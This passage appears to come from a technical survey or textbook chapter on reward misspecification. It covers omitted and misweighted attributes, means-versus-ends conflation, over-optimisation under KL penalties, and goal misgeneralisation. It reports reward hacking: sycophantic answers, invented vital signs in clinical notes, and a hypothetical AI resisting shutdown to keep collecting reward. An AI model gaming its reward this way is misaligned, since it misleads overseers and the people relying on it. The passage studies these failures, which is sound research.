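The swap in the proof of the first theorem works only if the omitted attribute competes with the counted ones for resources. If cleaner floors also meant cleaner air, a robot rewarded only for clean floors would gain nothing by spoiling the air. Preventing the robot from changing the omitted attributes would also avoid the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the world that starts at (2, 2), a robot that cannot change beauty raises happiness to 4 and achieves a policy bias of 0.76 instead of 0.09. They admit that it is hard to keep a robot from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

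A robot can destroy an omitted attribute through carelessness as well as through competition. The basic model allows a robot to waste a million units of beauty while gaining a millionth of a unit of happiness. Switching such a robot off immediately is the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss. To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers omitted attributes only when that helps the counted ones. If the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, an efficient robot's small improvements in proxy utility also raise true utility.

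The theorem shows that utility can fall without limit by comparing worlds with lower and lower floors, but in any real situation the floors are fixed. Neth makes this objection using the start at (2, 2), where compactness holds and the robot still does some good. Neth also objects that compactness is too demanding, because it rules out any true utility that has a lowest possible level. At that level, the set in the theorem contains every state within the budget, and this set is unbounded because the theorem ignores the floors.

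For example, true utility could be 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states as x + y does, and the robot still ends up in the corner with no beauty, but compactness no longer holds. Starting from (3, 3), the policy bias is −9.9 instead of −2.7. The sign stays the same because the order of the states does, but the size depends on how utility is scaled between them. A loss can therefore be severe by this measure even if utility has a lower bound.

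Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every best state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it can't reach a best state, and its policy bias is below 1. *Actual Balance*, the stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now and that losing it completely would leave the world worse than it is today, however much the other attributes improved. The policy bias is then negative. These conditions give the right answer in both examples. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, which is less than the 6 available at (3, 3) but more than the 4 at (2, 2).

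Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion it supports, because it rules out in advance that the gains could make up for the loss. But it turns a mathematical condition into a question that people might be able to answer without measuring utility. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance. If papers of the least possible significance would leave research worse off than it is now, no matter how many the department published, then maximising the count will eventually do harm.

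Neth's conditions and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems establish only that the harm arrives eventually. They do not specify the robot's path, so they do not show how quickly the harm arrives. In the table, a robot that stopped after its first free improvement would be almost as good as the best one, and a weak optimiser might never get further. The results also apply only to a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers could avoid the loss by changing which attributes the proxy counts, but Neth replies that this would require measuring attributes that were left out because nobody could measure them.

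### A complete list with the wrong weights

Omitting an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and a weight that is too small can do as much harm. Suppose the proxy in the two-attribute world is x + wy, which gives beauty the wrong weight. Both floors are at 0, and the world starts at (3, 3).

| Weight w on beauty | Final state | True utility | Policy bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 1 |
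| 0.5 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | (4, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 | −1.48 |
| 0.05 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −2.72 |

If the weight on beauty is half the correct value, the robot loses about a quarter of the possible gain. At a quarter of the correct weight, it does no good, and at a twentieth, it ends in the same place as if its reward had omitted beauty.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies like these, which rise with every attribute people care about but may trade those attributes off differently than people do. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, expected true value eventually stays at or below η, however the agent optimises. They consider bounded sets of possible states, so their results don't depend on unlimited losses.

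The theorem for these proxies depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. An η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less. In the two-attribute world, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, each worth about 4.25, so a proxy that includes both attributes guarantees no more true value than one that omits an attribute. But if happiness and beauty did not compete, the frontier would be a single state, and optimizing any proxy that rose with both would lead there.

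Cross and colleagues also show that designers can't rule out catastrophe by making the agent's values agree with people's almost everywhere. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. An agent that gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1 agrees with people on three of the four settings and still chooses the crash. In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues construct a catastrophic proxy for any level of agreement short of perfect by adding a very narrow spike of high value at the state that people like least.

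They caution that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they call the spike "not particularly natural". Estimating the likelihood would require an assumption about which value functions training tends to produce. The result about trade-offs is more worrying in practice, because a wrong exchange rate between two attributes is a much more ordinary mistake than a spike at the worst possible state.

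### Rewarding the means

A reward can be wrong even if it includes everything that matters at the correct weight. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that mistakes a means (an *instrumental goal*) for an end (a *terminal goal*) will instead serve her more and more vegetables.

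The model separates the reward of a state from its *value*. The reward r(s) is how good it is to be in state s right now. The value V(s) also takes into account what comes next. It is the expected sum of all rewards from s onwards, each measured relative to the long-run average, if the agent acts optimally. A learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, for some positive number c and some number k,

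c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s), with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

The numbers c and k allow for rewards on different scales. The degree of conflation, β, is close to 0 when the learned reward is almost correct and equals 1 when the learned reward is just the value.

Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states. In an office version of it, a robot in the *common state* waits outside a busy meeting room and gets a reward of 0. At each step, the room becomes free with a small probability ε, and the robot can then go to the sink to fill a bucket. Filling the bucket is the instrumental goal, and its reward is −1 because it takes effort. From the sink, the robot can clean the room, which is the terminal goal and has a reward of M, or stay and fill another bucket. After cleaning the room, it always goes back to waiting.

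Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step instead of by a discounted sum. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. A robot that cleans whenever it can waits 15 steps on average, spends one step at the sink and one cleaning, and earns 19 in total, so its average is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy goes to the sink and fills buckets forever, and it averages −1.

The sink's value is high because a clean room comes next. If waiting has a value of 0, the sink has a value of 16.76 and the clean room 18.88. The table shows what happens as the learned reward, which is scaled so that waiting earns 0, includes more of this value. The reference for policy bias is a robot that waits forever.

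| Degree of conflation β | Learned reward at the sink | Learned reward for a clean room | Learned average if it cleans | Learned average if it stays at the sink | Policy bias of the preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −0.89 |

The change comes at a β of about 0.126. Even in the third row, a clean room earns twelve times as much as a bucket, so the learned reward would seem to rank the two correctly to anyone who read it. But cleaning the room means another 15 steps of waiting, while the robot can fill a bucket at every step. Once a bucket earns more than the average reward per step of the full cleaning cycle, the robot never leaves the sink.

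Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For example, if a clean room is worth 1,000 and the wait is 1,000 steps, a β of just over 0.2 percent is enough.

### Where conflation is dangerous

The example works only if the high-reward state is hard to visit often and the agent can spend as much time as it likes in another state with high value but low reward. If the meeting room had a 50 percent chance of becoming free at each step, β would have to reach about 0.63 to keep the robot at the sink. If the room were always free, no degree of conflation would keep it there. A tap that shut off when the bucket was full would also solve the problem, because the robot could then collect the sink's reward only once for each room it cleaned.

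Potential shaping also adds something like value to the reward, but it rewards only *changes* in potential. Without discounting, a robot that stays at the sink earns nothing extra. In a conflated reward, the sink itself has a high reward, which the robot collects at every step it stays there. Designers can therefore safely reward progress, as long as they take the reward back when the progress is undone and give none for standing still.

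Marklund and colleagues discuss a related alternative, studied by Knox and colleagues, that rewards each action by its *advantage*, the value of taking that action minus the value of acting optimally. In the office example, going from the sink to the room has an advantage of 0, while filling another bucket has an advantage of −2.12. An agent that maximises exact advantages still cleans the room. But Knox and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The best cycle earns exactly zero under this reward, so an error that makes any other cycle slightly positive is enough to mislead the agent.

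### How conflation gets into a learned reward

Designers sometimes put means into a reward on purpose, because an agent learns faster if it gets frequent rewards for progress. Means can also end up in a reward unintentionally, when people compare short clips of behaviour. Suppose one clip shows the robot waiting outside the room and another shows it arriving at the sink. A person who prefers the second clip probably does so because they expect a clean room to follow, not because they value the robot's being at the sink for its own sake.

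Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding up the rewards in a clip and then adding the value of its last state. A common reward-learning method assumes that people add up only the rewards. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, their shared beginning cancels out, and the person's preference depends only on the difference in value between the final states. The method treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant, so β is 1.

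More comparisons of this kind would not help, because the error comes from the behavioural model. In the office example with ε at 1/15, the learned reward keeps the robot at the sink whenever a clean room is worth more than about 1.08, barely more than the effort of filling the bucket. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this mixture to lead to bad policies too, although their theorem covers only the short clips.

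Video games provide some evidence of the problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the game has both dangerous properties, since the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. The boat in CoastRunners behaved in much the same way, hitting targets that were supposed to be a means of getting round the course. Neither case is a controlled test. For example, nobody measured the degree of conflation in the ladder agent's reward or varied it to see when the agent would leave the ladder.

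The other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist might treat patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods. If its reward were learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts, it might be rewarded for each short success but not after a cure, since a cured patient stops coming. The therapist could then keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, indefinitely. If people wanted an AI system to shut down, a conflated reward might reward it for steps towards shutting down, and it could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the usual argument that a system resists shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

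Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They proved their theorem only for the three-state world and left a more general version to future work. The model is much more useful for showing how such a failure could happen than for predicting how often it will.

### How each error misdirects a policy

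In both examples, the size of the error poorly predicts the size of the harm. Raising beauty's weight from 0 to 0.05 changes nothing, and neither does reducing the degree of conflation from 1 to 0.15. Further corrections improve the happiness robot's policy gradually, but the bucket robot switches suddenly from the worst policy to the best. The robots differ because the happiness robot can choose any mixture along a curved frontier, while the bucket robot chooses between a few distinct routines. The type of error doesn't explain the difference, since a proxy with the wrong weights would also cause a sudden switch under the straight budget x + y ≤ 5.

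The signs designers would notice depend on the error. A robot trained on a reward that omits vases still cleans the floor, so the number of clean offices rises and looks like success. Only someone who checks the vases will see the harm. A robot trained on a reward that conflates the means with the end stops producing the result people wanted. Counting clean rooms would reveal this within a day, even though the robot's return under the learned reward was excellent.

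The two errors also need different remedies. A reward that omits something needs another term, with roughly the right weight. A conflated reward needs to give less for intermediate steps, or to reward only changes in progress. Designers who try to prevent omissions by rewarding everything that people like to see may therefore add full buckets along with the vases, replacing one error with the other.

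## How hard a partly correct reward can be optimised

The vase robot's learned reward counts only dirt, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would clean recklessly. Training usually moves an agent gradually from its initial behaviour towards behaviour with a higher learned return, and *optimisation pressure* is how strongly it does so. Light pressure on this reward makes the robot better at its real job, but heavy pressure leaves it worse than before training.

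### Reweighting four policies

Suppose the robot picks one of its four policies at random at the start of each run. Before training, it wanders on 97 percent of runs and uses each of the other three policies on 1 percent. Training multiplies each policy's probability by exp(λ × learned return), where λ is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the table, the reference is the untrained mixture and the best policy is careful cleaning.

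| λ | Wandering | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Learned return | True return | Policy bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.21 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 79% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 3.49 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 12% | 24% | 48% | 8.16 | 2.76 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 24% | 65% | 9.41 | 2.40 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 87% | 9.85 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 9.95 | 0.35 | −0.11 |

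At first, training mostly replaces wandering, which has a true return of 1, with three policies whose true returns average 5. Once wandering is gone, further optimisation can only shift probability among those three, and the reckless one gains. The true return peaks near λ = 0.7 and falls below its starting value at about λ = 1.8, while the learned return rises throughout.

As λ increases, the true return changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the learned and true returns under the current mixture. The covariance is positive at first because wandering scores low on both. It turns negative, and the true return starts to fall, once the mixture consists mainly of careful, brisk and reckless cleaning, which the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

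The starting policy therefore matters as much as the reward. If the robot cleaned carefully on 98 percent of runs and split the rest between brisk and reckless cleaning, even the slightest optimisation pressure would lower its true return. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues found four patterns true return can follow as pressure increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

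The reweighting formula, known as *exponential tilting*, comes from a common way of training language models. Designers ask for the highest average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty is 1/λ times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's choices. Exponential tilting solves this problem exactly. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use it as an idealised model of training, and their analysis shows how little protection rarity gives. Suppose a model produces a bad output with probability ε and the proxy scores that output γ higher than a good one. Half of the outputs will be bad once

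λ = (1/γ) × log((1 − ε)/ε).

With γ = 1, this takes a pressure of 4.6 if bad outputs start at 1 percent, and 6.9 if they start at 0.1 percent. Making bad outputs ten times rarer therefore adds only about 2.3 to the pressure needed. An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss the problem, because if the true rewards are 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, the proxy's average squared error in the 1 percent case is only 0.04.

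### Rewards that are safe at any pressure

Designers would not need to worry about how hard they optimise a learned reward if raising the learned return could never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. In an unhackable pair, one reward may still rank two policies equally when the other does not.

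The paper's room-cleaning robot shows how easily this property can fail. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can only choose which set of rooms to clean, the proxy never reverses the true order of two sets. This changes if the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. That policy has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

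If the robot can use any policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest for policies that can remember a coin toss. A weighted coin can then choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. For any other policy, some weight makes this mixture match its return under the first reward, and some weight does the same under the second. If the two weights differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat that policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which unhackable rewards do not allow. The two weights must therefore be equal for each policy, which makes the rankings identical.

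The result also holds for policies without memory and for any set of policies that has some volume. Policies that act almost deterministically form such a set. So do the policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return, which means competent training doesn't avoid the problem.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two of them visit states or take actions with different frequencies, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the list differently. But finding one requires knowledge of the true reward. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together, with one worth 1 and the other 1.5, a proxy that values all three rooms equally is unhackable for the finite list. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen.

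The researchers admit that unhackability is a very strict standard. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it undervalues are ones that training would never find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward may therefore never lead to hacking, so they suggest that future work should weight disagreements between the proxy and the true reward by how likely training is to encounter them. They also conclude that designers who use an ordinary proxy must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

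### The turn at the boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically when more optimisation starts to hurt. It represents each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, and deterministic policies are at its corners. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and improving a policy under that reward means moving its occupancy measure further in that direction.

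If we treat each cleaning run as a single action, the robot's polytope is a tetrahedron with one policy at each corner. Moving probability from one policy to another leaves the total at 1, so only differences between rewards matter. Subtracting the average from each reward gives (−5.25, 0.75, 1.75, 2.75) for the learned reward and (−3, 4, 3, −4) for the true one, in the order wandering, careful, brisk and reckless. The angle between these two directions is 73 degrees, which is less than 90, so moving straight in the learned direction also raises the true return.

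The robot's policy can't keep changing in the same direction, because no probability can fall below zero. The table shows points along the path that raises the learned return as steeply as possible.

| Point on the path | Wandering | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.21 | 1.12 |
| Wandering used up | 0% | 15% | 33% | 52% | 9.37 | 3.52 |
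| Careful used up | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 9.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The true return rises until the path reaches the face of the tetrahedron where the robot never wanders. There the path has to turn, and reckless runs start to replace careful ones. Each turn creates a risk of harm. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in learned return per unit of distance shrinks along the path, which explains why harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

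They turn this into a stopping rule for designers who don't know the true reward but are confident that its angle to the learned reward is at most θ. The designers should stop optimising as soon as the gain in learned return per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the learned reward after its average is subtracted. For the cleaning robot, that length is 6.2, so with θ at 73 degrees the threshold is 5.9. The robot gains 6.2 per unit of distance on the first stretch and only 1.4 on the second, so the rule stops it at the first turn, where the policy bias is 0.35. To continue past that turn, the designers would have to be confident that the angle was at most about 13 degrees.

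The rule is cautious because it stops when any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if most of the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards and built a series of proxies between the two. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, true return fell from an earlier peak as optimisation pressure increased. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because these were random rewards in small worlds, real proxies could do better or worse.

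John Wentworth raised an important objection to the researchers' blog post of the same title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that if a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. In the familiar failures, such as a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes, the proxy was accurate only until people changed their behaviour. One of the researchers agreed that their angle often fails to match how close two rewards seem in practice. It gives equal weight to every state and action, including those nobody would see before optimisation began, so two rewards can agree almost perfectly on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. Another commenter feared that the rule would stop an agent in a Mario game before its first obstacle, because an early move to the right also makes falling into a pit more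 likely. Someone replied that a small enough angle would rule out a true reward for falling into pits, but getting a trustworthy limit on the angle remains an open problem.

### Agreement where the reference policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward only under a reference policy. The correlation, r, weights each state and action by how often that policy visits it, rather than equally, so the two rewards may differ greatly for states and actions the policy rarely or never visits. For the untrained cleaning robot, r is 0.66.

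The correlation gives a lower limit on the true improvement. Let ΔT and ΔL be the changes in true and learned return from the reference policy, and let σ_T and σ_L be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Then

ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × (ΔL/σ_L − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares the occupancy measures of the two policies. It is the sum of the new policy's squared frequencies, each divided by the matching frequency under the reference policy, minus 1. The inequality holds because the learned reward consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part that does not. The second part averages out under the reference policy, and χ² limits how much a new policy can gain from it. The new policy must also stay within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits.

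At λ = 0.7, the formula guarantees that the cleaning robot's true return rises by at least 1.32, and it actually rises by 1.64. At λ = 3, the formula guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.88, and it actually falls by 0.77.

Designers can also choose the policy that maximises the lower limit, which is learned return minus σ_L√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². For the cleaning robot, this policy is a mixture of 27 percent careful, 33 percent brisk and 40 percent reckless. Its true return is 4.49, compared with 2.76 for exponential tilting at its best. Under the chi-squared penalty, probabilities rise linearly with learned return, so policies that score 8, 9 and 10 get similar shares. Under a KL penalty they rise exponentially, so the reckless policy gains a larger share than the others sooner. Neither penalty distinguishes reckless cleaning from good cleaning, and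 the robot still needs a better reward because it breaks vases on 40 percent of its runs even under the chi-squared penalty.

The KL penalty can fail much worse when a proxy occasionally gives enormous scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates a result by Kwa and colleagues that the average proxy reward can then grow without limit under any KL budget, however small. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that puts 0.1 percent of its probability on scores above a million raises the average by about a thousand, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.03, while its chi-squared divergence is about a trillion. If those scores are errors, the KL penalty barely discourages the policy from exploiting them.

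Laidlaw and colleagues also compare occupancy measures instead of the probabilities of individual actions, because small changes in action can add up. In their glucose simulation, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in action probabilities would still have been small.

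The tests of these ideas used four realistic settings, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations described earlier. In the fourth, a language model was trained to maximise the score from a small reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Each figure is the median true return over five training runs.

| Setting | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on occupancy | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
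|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

Without any penalty, the language model's true return fell to 9.16. For this model, actions and occupancy are equivalent because it gives a single response to each prompt. The last column corresponds to a policy bias of 0.84 for traffic, 0.11 for the pandemic and 0.86 for glucose, calculated in the same way as for the unpenalised policies earlier. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on state frequencies alone did better than every other penalty, including the chi-squared penalty, reaching −10.24.

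These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work. The researchers tried several strengths for each and reported the one with the highest true return, which designers who lack the true reward could not do. Such designers could instead use the formula for the penalty's strength, but it depends on r, which they would have to estimate from some trusted measurements.

### More capable agents

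The first three settings came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early systematic study of how an agent's capability affects reward hacking. They built nine faulty proxies across four environments, the fourth being the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one monitored only part of the road network. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

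Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true return, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway by slightly slowing the others, and only larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The designers could not have foreseen this from the small networks' results, because the larger networks adopted a different strategy once they could represent it. Similarly, a vase robot with slow motors would seem safe until someone fitted faster ones.

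Pan and colleagues checked three other kinds of capability. More training steps in Riverraid first raised the true return and then lowered it. More precise control of the cars left the proxy return about the same but reduced the true return. More testing for infections in the pandemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

Greater capability didn't always reduce the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points from checkpoints, so they improved on both measures. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it stayed alive without playing. The study is evidence that a proxy that was safe with weaker agents may not be safe with stronger ones. Its five out of nine figure doesn't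 estimate how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty.

### Over-optimisation of language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this question in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and measured how the gold reward changed as they optimised against each proxy. According to the summary by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then declined. Karwowski and colleagues report that larger reward models and more training data weakened the effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appeared both in reinforcement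 learning and in *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

If true rewards follow a normal distribution, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-n sampling makes this limit easier to understand. Choosing the best of n responses produces a KL divergence of about log n − 1 when n is large. For n = 100, K is about 3.6, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge.

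Aouad and colleagues asked how the amount of preference data changes this limit. In their model, comparisons reveal something only about the responses that appear in them, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. This gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, so the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

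They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the value of n at which the gold reward peaked. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the test is strong evidence for slow growth but weak evidence for the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. They used the gold model to locate each peak, so designers who have only a proxy would need another way to find it.

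The mathematical model also shows that over-optimisation does not have to cause a decline. The proxy in its proof gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops helping but does no harm on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from proxies that give some responses a higher reward than their data justify.

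In one experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. Before tilting, the model adopted the wrong answer only 3.1 percent of the time, but the judge that supplied the proxy reward gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. Exponential tilting at a pressure of 4 raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. The researchers computed this result from the model's probabilities without retraining it.

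They then corrected the judge with true labels. When they drew answers from the original model, 97 percent of the labels went to correct answers, and the error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels. They did much better by labelling the outputs that optimisation would make common. This method, *envelope sampling*, starts from the model that training on the judge would produce and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. Half of the labels then went to wrong answers, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1 percent.

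In a second experiment, researchers trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even invented ones. Before training, the researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0 percent. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the reference judgements in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors would rate the notes.

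Updating the reward model during training may also help, but results so far are mixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one reward model learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought it back into line with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps every time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was harder to over-optimise. Higher accuracy on a fixed test may not be enough. The survey also describes reward models that reason before scoring, which did better on validation tasks but often did worse when researchers trained policies on them.

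In some runs, the true reward never improves, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A designer who watched only the proxy would have thought the model was improving.

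The KL penalty remains the usual safeguard. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training omits it, including reasoning training with rule-based rewards. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. With a strict penalty, the vase robot would still wander in most runs, and careful cleaning would be its best choice only if the reward counted vases.

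## Goals that training cannot tell apart

A policy can be biased away from the goal even when every reward it received in training was correct. Suppose the cleaning robot receives the right reward for each unit of dirt it removes, but in all the training offices the dirt lies on blue mats. A robot that looks for dirt and a robot that vacuums blue mats receive the same reward there, so the rewards alone can't determine which kind of robot training will produce. The designers then send the robot to a building with clean mats and 8 units of dirt on the bare floor. A robot that looks for dirt would remove all 8 units and a wandering robot would remove 2, but the mat robot removes none. Measured against the wandering robot, the mat robot's policy bias is 1 in the training offices and −0.33 in the new building. If half of the dirt in the new building had been on the mats, the bias there would have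 been +0.33, so its sign depends on how much the two goals overlap in the new building.

This is goal misgeneralisation. It resembles partial identifiability, except that the reward is known and the training leaves open how the policy will behave elsewhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) define it formally in *CoinRun*, a paper named after a video game. Let R be the true reward, R′ some other reward, and π_R and π_R′ the policies that maximise them. A policy π misgeneralises if

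in the training environments, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R,

in the new environments, π ≈ π_R′ but π ≉ π_R,

where ≈ means that two policies behave in nearly the same way. For the robot, R counts dirt and R′ counts vacuumed mats.

### Wrong reward, wrong goal or lost skill

A low true return in a new building could also mean that the learned reward is wrong there, or that the robot has stopped working properly. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores badly even on the reward it was trained on.

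| Problem | Learned return in the new building | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | High | Skilled |
| Misgeneralised goal | Low | Skilled, but at something else |
| Lost competence | Low | Unskilled |

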